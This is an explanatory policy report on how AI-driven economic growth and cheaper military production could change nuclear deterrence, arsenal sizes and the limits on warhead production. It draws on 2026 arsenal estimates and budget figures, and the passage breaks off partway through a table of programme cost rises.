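# How Economic Growth and New Weapons from AI and Robotics Could Change Nuclear Risk

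## How can technology change the risk of nuclear war?

Nuclear risk is the chance that someone will use nuclear weapons, combined with the harm that would follow. Nine states have these weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. New technology has changed the risk several times since 1945, as hydrogen bombs, long-range missiles and missile-carrying submarines came into service. Artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics could change it again by making nuclear weapons, and defences against them, cheaper relative to national income, and by changing what weapons, sensors and command systems can do. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) forecasts that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. This may well prove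 too high, but states planned their nuclear forces around roughly today's costs, and a much smaller saving could upset some of those plans.

### Probability and severity

The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) breaks risk into four questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, what the consequences would be, and over what period. Severity depends on the number and kind of weapons and on their targets, and ranges from the use of one small weapon on a battlefield to the destruction of several big cities. Nobody can measure probability or severity well. The only nuclear attacks in history are those on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so analysts have to rely on near misses, war games, models and expert judgement.

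A technology can make nuclear war more likely yet reduce the expected harm, so probability and severity need separate treatment. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year and that such a war would kill 100 million people. The expected toll is then 1 million deaths a year. Now suppose that more accurate weapons let an attacker use smaller explosions against missile bases, so that a war would kill 20 million, but that leaders who foresee a less terrible war become twice as likely to start one. The probability rises to 2% a year, while the expected toll falls to 400,000 deaths a year. If a war would instead kill 70 million, the expected toll would rise to 1.4 million a year. In general, a technology that multiplies probability by *a* and severity by *b* raises expected harm whenever *a* × *b* is greater than 1.

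An average like this doesn't show the worst cases, so risk analysts often prefer a curve showing the chance that harm will exceed each level.

The example is realistic. According to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the American B61-12 gravity bomb, whose production ended in 2024, has a guided tail kit that makes it more accurate than older versions. It can therefore destroy a target with a lower yield and less radioactive fallout. Pimpale suggests that very precise weapons could reduce the death toll of a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands, a level of loss that states have been willing to accept when starting wars. His figure covers only the first strike, and the total would be far higher if the victim managed to retaliate.

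### Deterrence and the second strike

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that for deterrence to work, the adversary has to believe that achieving its aims would require too great a sacrifice or is too uncertain, or that the penalty for acting outweighs the gain. The threat depends on the ability to carry it out after absorbing a nuclear attack, which strategists call a second-strike capability. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) defines mutual assured destruction as the condition in which two rivals each recognise that both have this capability.

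Owning nuclear weapons does not guarantee this ability. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) estimated that if Russia attacked ten obsolete bombers with ten thousand missiles, the chance of one bomber surviving would be about one in a million, even if they stood at ten separate points in very strong shelters. A journalist had written that such a force, carrying ten hydrogen bombs, would be enough to deter Russia. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force must clear. It has to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences there, and destroy its targets in spite of shelters and evacuation. Failure at any one of them spoils the retaliation, so the number of warheads is a poor measure of how secure a deterrent is. A new technology can make any of the six easier or harder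 to clear.

A counterforce strike is an attack on an enemy's nuclear forces, meant to prevent or limit retaliation. Lalwani described destroying the whole arsenal at once as one way to undermine a second strike. An attacker might instead disable nuclear command and control, the people, sensors, communications and procedures leaders use to warn, order and restrain their forces. Or it might build missile defences that could stop whatever the victim still launched.

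States with vulnerable missiles can adopt a policy of launch on warning, which means firing when sensors indicate an incoming attack, before any warhead has landed. This saves the missiles from destruction, but a false alarm could start a war. Russia and the United States guard against this by requiring two independent detection methods to confirm an attack. China seems to be building a similar system. Kristensen and Korda cite a US Defense Department assessment that Chinese satellites can detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes.

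Crisis stability means that neither side would gain by striking first in a crisis. It depends on the make-up of the forces as well as their size. For example, two rivals might each have 100 missiles in underground silos, with two warheads needed to destroy each silo. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker would need 200 missiles to destroy the other side's 100, but it has only 100. If every missile carries ten warheads, 20 missiles can destroy all 100 of the enemy's, along with the 1,000 warheads they carry. Whoever fires first then has a large advantage, and each side knows that the other knows it. This is why multiple-warhead missiles are widely considered among the most destabilising developments in nuclear strategy, as Kristensen and Korda report.

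Vulnerable forces invited attack before nuclear weapons existed. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of lecture notes, gives the example of American B-17 bombers in the Philippines in 1941. The United States hoped the bombers would deter Japan, but they were lined up for a quick take-off, which made them an attractive target. Japan struck first and destroyed bombers on the ground. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that a nuclear force that can survive an attack also reduces the danger from false alarms, because its owner can safely wait.

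### How nuclear forces survive

Silos are in known locations, so they rely on strength to survive an attack. The Heritage Foundation's *America’s Strategic Deterrent* argues that they can withstand all but multiple strikes from high-yield warheads, which means an attacker would have to use many warheads. Heritage is an advocacy think tank that favours keeping these missiles, but the arithmetic supports this point. The United States has 400 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in silos, with one warhead on each. To send two warheads at each silo, Russia would have to use 800, about half of the strategic warheads it has on ballistic missiles, to destroy 400 American ones. Better accuracy makes silos more vulnerable, because an attacker might need only one warhead per silo instead of two.

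Mobile launchers are large vehicles that carry a nuclear missile and can leave their base to avoid attack. Russia and China both have them. The vehicles are easy to destroy, so they depend on moving often and hiding under netting or bridges or in tunnels. The United States has none, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told 80,000 Hours that the reason was political, because the public would not accept nuclear missiles on its roads.

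Ballistic missile submarines are the hardest nuclear launchers to find. Seawater blocks radar and distorts sound, and the boats are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. Britain relies on submarines alone for its nuclear force and always keeps at least one on patrol. An attacker that missed a single American submarine could face retaliation with 80 to 100 warheads, because each boat has room for 20 missiles with an average of four to five warheads each.

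Bombers are easy to destroy on the ground, so to survive they must take off in time or be spread over many airfields. Both are expensive. American bombers in 1956 spent about 4% of the month in the air, and Wohlstetter judged that keeping a third of them up continuously would be extremely expensive. Dispersal was worse, because each new base cost far more than the one extra weapon the enemy needed to hit it. Analysts express this as a cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to cancel out a weapon divided by what the other side spends to add it. A low ratio favours the side cancelling out the weapon. Bombers are still vulnerable on the ground. After Ukrainian drones damaged several Russian strategic bombers in 2025, Russia moved significant numbers of the remaining 60 or so to other airbases.

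### Arsenals and treaties in 2026

SIPRI estimates that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. Of these, 9,745 were in military stockpiles and available for use, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. 4,012 of the stockpiled warheads were deployed, meaning they were on missiles or at bases with operational forces. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed warheads were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

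| Country | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total, with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| World | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

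These are estimates, some of them rough. The commander of US Strategic Command put Russia's stockpile at about 4,600 in March 2026, some 200 above SIPRI's figure. The world total fell by 54 in a year because Russia and the United States dismantled old warheads, while stockpiles rose by about 130. Russia accounts for 91 of that rise, but Kristensen and Korda attribute the Russian change largely to revisions to their own estimates. Even so, SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) forecasts that new deployments will soon outpace dismantlement.

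Treaties now do less to limit the number of nuclear weapons. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), criticised President Trump for rejecting a Russian offer to keep observing the central limits while the two sides negotiated. Lewis and Stein, in *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), the American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen in November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable and made no plan for arms control talks. New START's expiry also ended the official declarations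 that outsiders could use to check their estimates of the American and Russian arsenals.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which 191 states seek to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, remains in force. On 22 May 2026, its review conference ended without consensus for the third time in a row. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) attributes the final breakdown to disagreement over Iran. Negotiators had already dropped from the draft a reference to maintaining human control over nuclear weapons.

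### Six routes from technology to nuclear risk

The simplest way technology could change the risk of nuclear war is by making larger arsenals affordable. The researcher Carl Shulman has argued that if AI and robots made an economy many times bigger, the same share of national income would buy many times more weapons. Mainly, a war fought with more warheads could be more destructive. Larger arsenals could also make war either more or less likely. A state with more submarines and launchers is harder to disarm, which calms a crisis, but a rival may think the state is preparing to strike first.

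Better detection mainly affects the probability of nuclear war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that once a state can locate its rival's missiles and submarines, it can strike preventively with less risk of retaliation, so the rival moves its own forces closer to hair-trigger alert and has to take ambiguous signs of attack seriously. How much certainty this requires is disputed. Lalwani doubts that a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know where every Chinese weapon was, and an attacker who is wrong about one submarine could lose its cities. Pimpale in effect replies that a state needs much less proof to fear an attack than to launch one, because a state that merely suspects its deterrent is failing has reason to add weapons and shorten its decision times.

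Detection can also make war less likely by exposing secret weapons programmes before they produce a bomb. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models a race between technologies that help a state build weapons secretly and technologies that help others detect them. It assumes a 50% chance of discovery when the two are evenly matched.

New means of delivery affect both the probability and the severity of nuclear war. Faster missiles leave less time to check a warning, and if a missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, the target can't tell which is coming. Greater accuracy can reduce deaths, as with the B61-12 bomb, but it can also make a strike more tempting. Submarine-launched missiles, however, made retaliation more secure when they were new.

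Missile defence could save lives by stopping warheads, and it might keep a single accidental launch from becoming a catastrophe. But it could also convince a country that it could strike first and survive the few missiles its rival had left, or lead the rival to build more missiles. Cost has been the main obstacle to missile defence. SIPRI cites an estimate of $1.2 trillion for Golden Dome, the planned American system.

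Crisis decisions mostly affect how likely nuclear war is. AI might speed up a military's assessment of an attack so much that leaders have no time to question it, or it might catch a false alarm that tired officers would have missed. Kristensen and Korda report a working assumption that AI now mainly supports nuclear command through tasks such as predictive maintenance, training and routine monitoring, though secrecy makes this hard to confirm. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, expects militaries to adopt AI slowly enough that agreements on its use will stay relevant for years. It sees more room for cooperation on AI than in traditional arms control.

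Shifts in relative power also mainly affect the probability of nuclear war. A state that expects a rival's AI lead to become overwhelming may prefer to fight or sabotage the rival early. But Winter-Levy points out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Russia's nuclear weapons still limit what the United States can force it to do. As long as the weaker state can reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack, it would not necessarily have to submit to its rival, and economic growth that helps it protect its nuclear forces could lower the risk of war.

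The routes can reinforce one another. If a state has 300 warheads and a rival can destroy 90% of them in a first strike, 30 remain. A missile defence that stops 80% of incoming warheads would let 60 through if the state launched all 300, but only six if it launched the surviving 30. Six warheads could kill millions if they hit cities, so a cautious attacker might still hold back.

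## How many nuclear weapons could a richer economy afford?

The number of nuclear weapons a country can afford depends on the size of its economy, the share of national income it is willing to spend on them, and the cost of buying and keeping each one. In an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Comment on "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction"*, Shulman (2020) used rough budget and price figures to argue that the United States and China could already build far larger arsenals than the world has ever had, even without the growth that AI and robots might bring.

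### Shulman's estimate

Shulman based his cost figures on a Brookings Institution estimate of U.S. spending on its nuclear arsenal. He put the marginal cost, meaning the cost of one more unit once the factories and designs exist, at about $20 million per weapon and $50–100 million per ICBM with everything included. In 2020 the United States spent over $700 billion on its military, about a thirtieth of GDP. At the height of the Cold War, in the 1950s and 1960s, it spent about a tenth, and the Soviet Union spent a larger share. In Shulman's scenario, both countries return to spending a tenth of GDP on their militaries and spend half of that on nuclear weapons.

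American GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020. A tenth of that is $2.1 trillion, and half of that tenth would buy 21,000 ICBMs a year at $50 million each, which fits Shulman's figure of more than 20,000 for each country. At $100 million each, it would buy 10,500. Ten years at 21,000 a year would produce 210,000 missiles, and with five warheads each, one country would have about a million warheads. This is how Shulman gets to "millions of warheads" for the two countries in a decade or so.

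The step from missiles to warheads is the weakest. If a warhead costs $20 million, $1.05 trillion buys at most 52,500 a year, even if the missiles are free. That is 525,000 in a decade, or about a million for both countries if China spends as much as the United States. If the $50 million covers a missile and one warhead, adding four more warheads raises the cost to $130 million, and the budget buys about 8,000 missiles and 40,000 warheads a year. Warheads would have to become much cheaper for arsenals to reach millions. Shulman expected economies of scale and better technology to lower the price.

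### What an extra warhead costs

The best official check on these prices is the Congressional Budget Office's *The Potential Costs of Expanding U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2020). The office estimated that the Pentagon would pay a one-time cost of $88 billion to $439 billion, in 2020 dollars, to go from the New START limit of 1,550 deployed warheads to 6,000, the limit in the START I treaty of 1991. New START counted a bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. Under the more realistic counting rules that the office used, the planned force already has about 1,880 deployed warheads, so each additional one would cost $21 million to $107 million.

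The range is so wide because American missiles can carry more warheads than they usually do. Submarine-launched missiles can take eight each, about twice their usual load, and silo-based missiles can take three instead of one. The office estimated that the Pentagon could use this spare room to reach 3,000 deployed warheads for about $100 million in total, less than $100,000 per added warhead, provided it had the warheads to load. But the planned force has room for only about 4,400, so a force of 6,000 needs new missiles, submarines or bombers. At the low end of the range, the United States fills all its launchers and buys as few new ones as it can. At the high end, it leaves one warhead on each silo-based missile, keeps its bombers half full and buys many more launchers. One version of this more expensive force adds 12 submarines and 586 bombers for $423 billion, including $321 billion for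 the bombers. Bombers can also fly non-nuclear missions, so it's debatable whether their whole price belongs in a nuclear budget.

Full loading also has military disadvantages. A heavier missile has a shorter range, so submarines would have to patrol closer to their targets. An enemy would also have more reason to attack the silos.

The office's prices for new launchers, without warheads, show how much loading matters:

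| Purchase | Price | Price per warhead, fully loaded | Price per warhead, usual load | Yearly upkeep per warhead, fully loaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One submarine and 18 missiles | $8.5 billion | $66 million | $126 million | $1.4 million |
| Ten silos and 11 ICBMs | $1.0 billion | $33 million | $100 million | $0.7 million |
| One bomber and ten cruise missiles | $0.5 billion | $63 million | $125 million | $5 million |

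Without a warhead, a silo and its missile therefore cost about $100 million, which is at the top of Shulman's range. Silos are still the cheapest way to add warheads.

The Congressional Budget Office left out of its total the costs of the Energy Department, which makes American warheads, because the details of the stockpile are secret. It roughly estimated that each new warhead would cost $15–20 million, including about $6 million for the plutonium core, which is close to Shulman's $20 million. If the larger force needed 3,000 new warheads, they would add $45–60 billion, raising the cost per added warhead to between $30 million and $112 million. The estimate is uncertain because the office based it on the cost of refurbishing old warheads. The office also left out the cost of new bases, training facilities and any expansion of the factories.

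At these official prices, a silo-based missile with three new warheads would cost about $160 million, so Shulman's budget of $1.05 trillion would buy about 6,600 missiles and 20,000 warheads a year. After ten years the United States would have nearly 200,000 new warheads. That is well short of Shulman's largest number, which is in the millions, but his main point still holds, because it is more than 50 times the present American stockpile and nearly three times the 70,000 or so weapons that the whole world had at the peak of the Cold War.

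Some prices have risen since. Liang (2026) reports in *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request* that the Navy now expects to pay $146.4 billion for its 12 new submarines, or $12.2 billion each, and other nuclear programmes have gone over budget.

### Upkeep limits the size of an arsenal

Shulman's calculation covers only the purchase of weapons. Each one also needs crews, guards, maintenance and spare parts while in service, so upkeep takes a larger share of a fixed budget as the arsenal grows. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a force of 6,000 deployed warheads would add $4–10 billion a year to the Pentagon's running costs if the United States relied on loading more warheads onto each launcher, and $24–28 billion a year if it bought more launchers. That is $0.9 million to $6.3 million a year for each added warhead. Most of the difference comes from bombers, each of which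 costs $40 million a year to run.

At $6.3 million a year, a budget of $1.05 trillion could keep about 167,000 warheads in service, but nothing would be left to replace them when they wore out. To find the number that a budget can sustain indefinitely, replacement has to be included:

*N* = *B* / (*u* + *c*/*L*)

Here *N* is the number of warheads, *B* the yearly budget, *u* the yearly upkeep per warhead, *c* the purchase price of a warhead and its share of a launcher, and *L* the number of years they last. If *L* is 30 years, each warhead costs about $10 million a year at the high end of the official estimates, where *c* is about $119 million with a new warhead included and *u* is $6.3 million. At the low end, *c* is about $35 million and *u* is $0.9 million, so each warhead costs about $2 million a year. Shulman's budget could then sustain between 100,000 and 500,000 warheads.

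Upkeep matters less during a rapid build-up. A year's upkeep for a missile in a silo is only 2% of the purchase price, so after ten years of buying as many as it could, a country would still have most of its budget left for new missiles. A bomber's yearly upkeep is 8% of its price, and after ten years upkeep would take more than half of the budget. A state that wanted as many warheads as possible quickly would probably choose missiles and deal with the upkeep later.

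### What the United States spends now

The Congressional Budget Office (2025) expects American nuclear forces to cost $946 billion between 2025 and 2034, or about $95 billion a year. Operating and supporting them accounts for $357 billion. Another $309 billion is for new missiles, submarines, bombers and refurbished warheads, $79 billion for modernising command and early-warning systems, and $72 billion for modernising laboratories and production plants. The remaining $129 billion allows for programmes going over budget, based on how often they have done so before.

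The budget request for 2027 is slightly higher than the ten-year average. The administration asked for $98 billion for nuclear weapons, with $71 billion for the Pentagon and $27.4 billion for the Energy Department, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2027 Defense Budget Request Briefing Book* (2026). The Energy Department's request is 35% above its regular funding for 2026, or 13% above if the 2026 total includes an extra $3.9 billion that Congress provided in a separate law, based on figures in the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026).

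The Joint Economic Committee (2026) of Congress puts American GDP at $33.0 trillion in the third quarter of 2026. The 2027 request for nuclear weapons and the yearly average of the ten-year estimate are each about 0.3% of GDP. The whole national defence request is $1.54 trillion, or about 4.7%. Without the $350 billion that depends on a separate budget bill, it would be about 3.6%. Liang notes that only a little of the $350 billion is for nuclear weapons, so the nuclear figure would hardly change without it.

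Shulman's scenario, by comparison, has 5% of GDP going to nuclear weapons, about 17 times the present share of 0.3%. Military spending would only have to double or triple, because he assumes that half of it would be nuclear. The Congressional Budget Office puts the nuclear share of defence funding at 7.4% in 2025, up from 3.9% in 2014. A country could reach Shulman's arsenals with much less political strain if its economy grew, because 0.3% of GDP would then buy more weapons.

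### Arsenals for larger economies

Prices have risen by roughly a quarter since 2020, so the official estimates imply a cost of about $3 million to $13 million a year per warhead in today's money. At a round figure of $10 million a year, towards the expensive end, the United States could sustain the following numbers of warheads:

| Size of the economy | 0.3% of GDP, today's costs | 0.3% of GDP, a tenth of today's costs | 5% of GDP, today's costs | 5% of GDP, a tenth of today's costs |
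|---|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 10,000 | 100,000 | 165,000 | 1.65 million |
| 3 times | 30,000 | 300,000 | 500,000 | 5 million |
| 10 times | 100,000 | 1 million | 1.65 million | 16.5 million |
| 100 times | 1 million | 10 million | 16.5 million | 165 million |

The first figure, 10,000, is well above the 3,700 warheads in the American stockpile because today's budget also pays for laboratories, early-warning satellites and the replacement of almost the entire force at once. Most of these costs would not grow in proportion to the number of warheads. The 2027 request averages about $26 million per warhead in the stockpile. If every additional warhead cost that much, the numbers in the table would be about 60% lower. An economy ten times as large could then sustain 37,000 warheads at today's share of GDP, still more than half the world's total at the Cold War peak.

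The effects of economic growth and lower weapon costs multiply. The tenfold fall in costs that Pimpale forecasts would increase the affordable arsenal as much as a tenfold rise in GDP, and the two together would make it 100 times larger. States might not want that many weapons, but at 100 times today's GDP, cost would do little to limit how many they built.

### How fast could AI make the economy grow?

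Forecasts of AI's effect on growth range from almost nothing to a doubling of the economy every few years. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews most of them. At the low end, the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. He thinks most tasks that AI affects are either low in value or ones it cannot yet do reliably. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, an American forecasting group, projects that AI will make GDP 3.7% larger by 2075, which would pay for 3.7% more warheads. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, expects AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over ten years in the countries most exposed to it.

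Karger and colleagues also surveyed economists and people working in AI companies and AI policy between October 2025 and February 2026. The median economist expected American GDP to grow by 2.5% a year in the late 2040s, hardly more than now. The economists gave a 14% chance, on average, to a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Even in that scenario, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% a year in the same period, with a range of 1% to 7%. The AI company and policy group expected 5.3%. Under the economists' forecast for this scenario, the economy in 2050 would be 25% larger than in their main forecast, so the affordable arsenal would also be 25% larger.

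The economists gave several reasons for expecting such capable machines to add so little to growth. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity much. Populations are ageing, trade wars may get worse, and power plants, chip factories and data centres take years to build. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, reports that some economists also doubted that a developed country could keep up double-digit growth, because none ever has. Those who forecast the fastest growth tended to expect AI to make major scientific discoveries that would outweigh these obstacles.

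Another reason for slow growth is that different kinds of work depend on one another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model production as a chain of essential tasks. If machines do 90% of the tasks almost for free, total output still depends on how quickly people can do the other 10%. In their model, automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation, so growth speeds up, but slowly. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy develop as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise expects large gains only once machines can do the vast majority of the essential tasks.

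Explosive growth, many times faster than today's, becomes possible in theory once machines can do both ordinary production and research. More output then pays for more machines, and their research makes machines more productive, so the economy doesn't have to wait for more people to be born and trained. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimate about a 50% chance of explosive growth by 2100 if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares two of the faster scenarios. In the one from economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, growth climbs to 18% a year over 20 years. Former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests in the other that 30% a year is possible by the end of this decade.

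These differences have a huge effect on when the larger arsenals would become affordable. At a constant rate of growth, the economy would need this many years to expand:

| Growth per year | To 3 times its size | To 10 times | To 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 44 | 93 | 187 |
| 3.5% | 32 | 67 | 134 |
| 5.3% | 21 | 45 | 89 |
| 18% | 7 | 14 | 28 |
| 30% | 4 | 9 | 18 |

If growth rises gradually to 18%, as in Korinek and Suh's scenario, the economy would be between six and seven times its present size by 2045 and would pass ten times its present size a few years later. In Aschenbrenner's scenario, it would pass that level in about 2036. On the economists' main forecast, it would not do so within the lifetime of anyone now in office.

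Recent data show little sign of explosive growth. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) shows the American economy growing at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, but it grew at 2.2% in the quarter before and a little more than 2% over the whole year. This is weak evidence against the faster scenarios, because most of them have growth taking off later. The survey closed in February 2026, so its forecasts don't reflect AI progress since then. But the respondents disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive, so faster progress might not have changed many minds.

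### Whether weapons get more expensive as wages rise

Growth lets a country afford more nuclear weapons only if their price rises more slowly than national income, which may not happen. When an economy becomes more productive, wages tend to rise everywhere, including in work that has become no more efficient. Economists call this cost disease. The usual example is a string quartet, which needs as many musicians as it did 200 years ago but has to pay them modern wages. If building a warhead always took the same number of hours of skilled human work, and wages rose as fast as GDP, a country ten times richer could afford no more warheads than before.

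The real case will probably lie somewhere in between. Suppose that human labour accounts for a share *h* of a weapon's cost today, that GDP and wages both become *m* times larger, and that all other costs stay the same. The price of a weapon then rises to *hm* + (1 − *h*) times its present level, and for the same share of GDP the country can afford this many times as many weapons:

*m* / (*hm* + 1 − *h*)

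If labour makes up half of the cost, a tenfold rise in GDP allows only 1.8 times as many weapons, and a hundredfold rise just under twice as many. However rich the country becomes, it cannot double its arsenal without spending a larger share of its income. If labour is a tenth of the cost, a tenfold rise in GDP allows about five times as many weapons, and the limit is ten times. A richer country could therefore afford the larger arsenals in the table only if robots and AI took over nearly all of the work of making and maintaining the weapons, including work done by suppliers.

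Fast growth might not raise wages. In one of Korinek's models, which Karger and colleagues describe, productivity grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse, because machines can do whatever workers do. Weapons could then become cheaper even where people still built them.

GDP may also be a poor guide to how many weapons an economy could make. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that robots could rapidly increase the number of factories, buildings and manufactured goods even if measured GDP grew more slowly. Missiles and submarines are manufactured goods, so they might become affordable sooner than the growth forecasts suggest. According to the paper, this expansion would start gradually, since people would have to help build the first capable robots.

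Mass production could lower prices further. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the price of solar panels per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold. That is a fall of about 27% for every doubling of capacity. If missiles followed the same curve, their price would fall tenfold only after total production had grown about 150-fold. Solar panels are an unusually favourable case, because they are simple, identical and sold by competing firms worldwide. The United States plans to buy only 12 of its new submarines and about 100 of its new bombers, which is too few for savings on that scale. Prices would therefore probably fall to a tenth of today's only after a state had decided to build a very large arsenal.

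## What limits nuclear weapons production, and could AI and robots remove those limits?

At official prices, the budget in Shulman's scenario would buy about 20,000 warheads a year. The United States plans to make 80 plutonium cores a year, and it probably won't reach that rate before the mid-2030s. At that rate, making the cores for 20,000 warheads would take 250 years. A richer country could pay for more factories, but it would have to wait for them, and for the necessary material, shipyards, trained staff and permits.

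### Plutonium, uranium and the plants that handle them

Fissile material, the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that a nuclear weapon needs, is not yet the tightest limit in the United States. The country stopped making both for weapons decades ago and relies on its Cold War stocks, which once supplied an arsenal of about 31,000 warheads. An arsenal of several hundred thousand would need new production on a scale no country has attempted. The Navy also needs enriched uranium for its reactors. At a May 2026 hearing, Senator Jack Reed warned that a plan for 15 nuclear-powered battleships would drain the reserves and force the government to speed up work on a new enrichment plant (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Energy*, 2026).

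Production of plutonium cores, called pits, is harder to expand. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made more than 1,000 a year for much of the Cold War, but it closed in 1989. Production later moved to Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which for years struggled to make more than a handful a year, according to the Arms Control Association. Los Alamos produced its first new pit of stockpile quality for the W87-1 warhead in October 2024. Its output since then is secret. The laboratory's director said that anyone who counted the pits would know how many W87-1 warheads the country had (Salem, *Director says LANL exceeds pit production objectives*). The law required at least 10 pits in fiscal 2024 and 20 in 2025, but officials would not say whether Los Alamos had made them, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

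The targets for pit production are public but keep changing. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that makes warheads, has planned since 2018 for 30 pits a year at Los Alamos and 50 at a new plant at Savannah River in South Carolina. *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount* (Liang, 2026) reported that the agency's deputy administrator, David Beck, asked Los Alamos in a February 2026 memo for 60 a year by the end of 2028. In May, Beck said that output there would triple by the end of the year (ExchangeMonitor, *Murray questions pit master schedule, Beck says LANL pits will triple*, 2026). Energy Secretary Chris Wright told the Senate that the goal was 100 pits in total by the end of the Trump administration, an average of about 25 a year over four years.

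The Savannah River plant will take much longer. NNSA expects to finish it in September 2035, 17 years after adopting the plan. In October 2026 it set a baseline of $23.5 billion for the main building, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026). If the plant makes 50 pits a year for 50 years, that building alone will cost $9.4 million per pit, more than the $6 million the Congressional Budget Office allowed in 2020 for the whole pit. At 125 a year, a rate NNSA has studied for the site, the figure would fall to $3.8 million. Extra money can't shorten the wait much. Defense Daily's *More Money Won’t Buy More Pits* reports that officials told senators they could not make 80 pits a year by 2030 even if Congress increased the budget.

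A modest build-up might not need new pits at all. *Plutonium Pit Production* (Spaulding, 2025), which opposes the new plants, says the United States has thousands of surplus pits in reserve. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, concluded in 2006 that most pits should last at least 100 years, and those in the stockpile are now 37 to 48 years old. *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (Spaulding and Asplund, 2026) reports that JASON's latest study again found that plutonium ages slowly and poses no imminent risk to the stockpile. JASON still wants the country to restore production in case problems appear later. If the surplus pits are usable, the United States could add a few thousand warheads before it needed new pits.

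In the long run, the largest arsenal a country can sustain equals the number of pits it makes each year multiplied by the number of years a pit lasts. If pits last 100 years, making 80 a year could sustain 8,000 warheads. *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* (Liang, 2026) reports that NNSA's draft environmental study also considers making up to 205 pits a year across the two sites. That rate could sustain about 20,000 warheads.

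Plants for other materials are late too. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026), a review by Congress's auditors, covers 28 large NNSA construction projects with a combined cost of more than $30 billion. Between 2023 and June 2025, total overruns on the projects with approved budgets grew from $2.1 billion to $4.8 billion, and their combined delays grew from 9 years to 30. Two buildings at one uranium plant account for about 80% of the extra cost. The auditors blame poor management by contractors, weak suppliers, and higher prices for equipment and materials. Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026) adds that NNSA still lacks the integrated schedule for its plutonium work that GAO recommended in 2020.

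US nuclear weapons production has had some successes. In September, NNSA (2026) announced it had finished one set of components for the B61-13 bomb seven months early. Two months later, NNSA reported in *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026) that the country could again make a specialised alloy used in its warheads. The factories had relied on a limited supply of old material for two decades, which shows how long a production skill can stay lost.

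### Missiles, submarines and rising prices

The price of American nuclear weapons has been rising, which is the opposite of what cheaper arsenals would require.

| Programme | Earlier estimate | Later estimate | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel ICBM | $77.7 billion | $140.9 billion | 81% |
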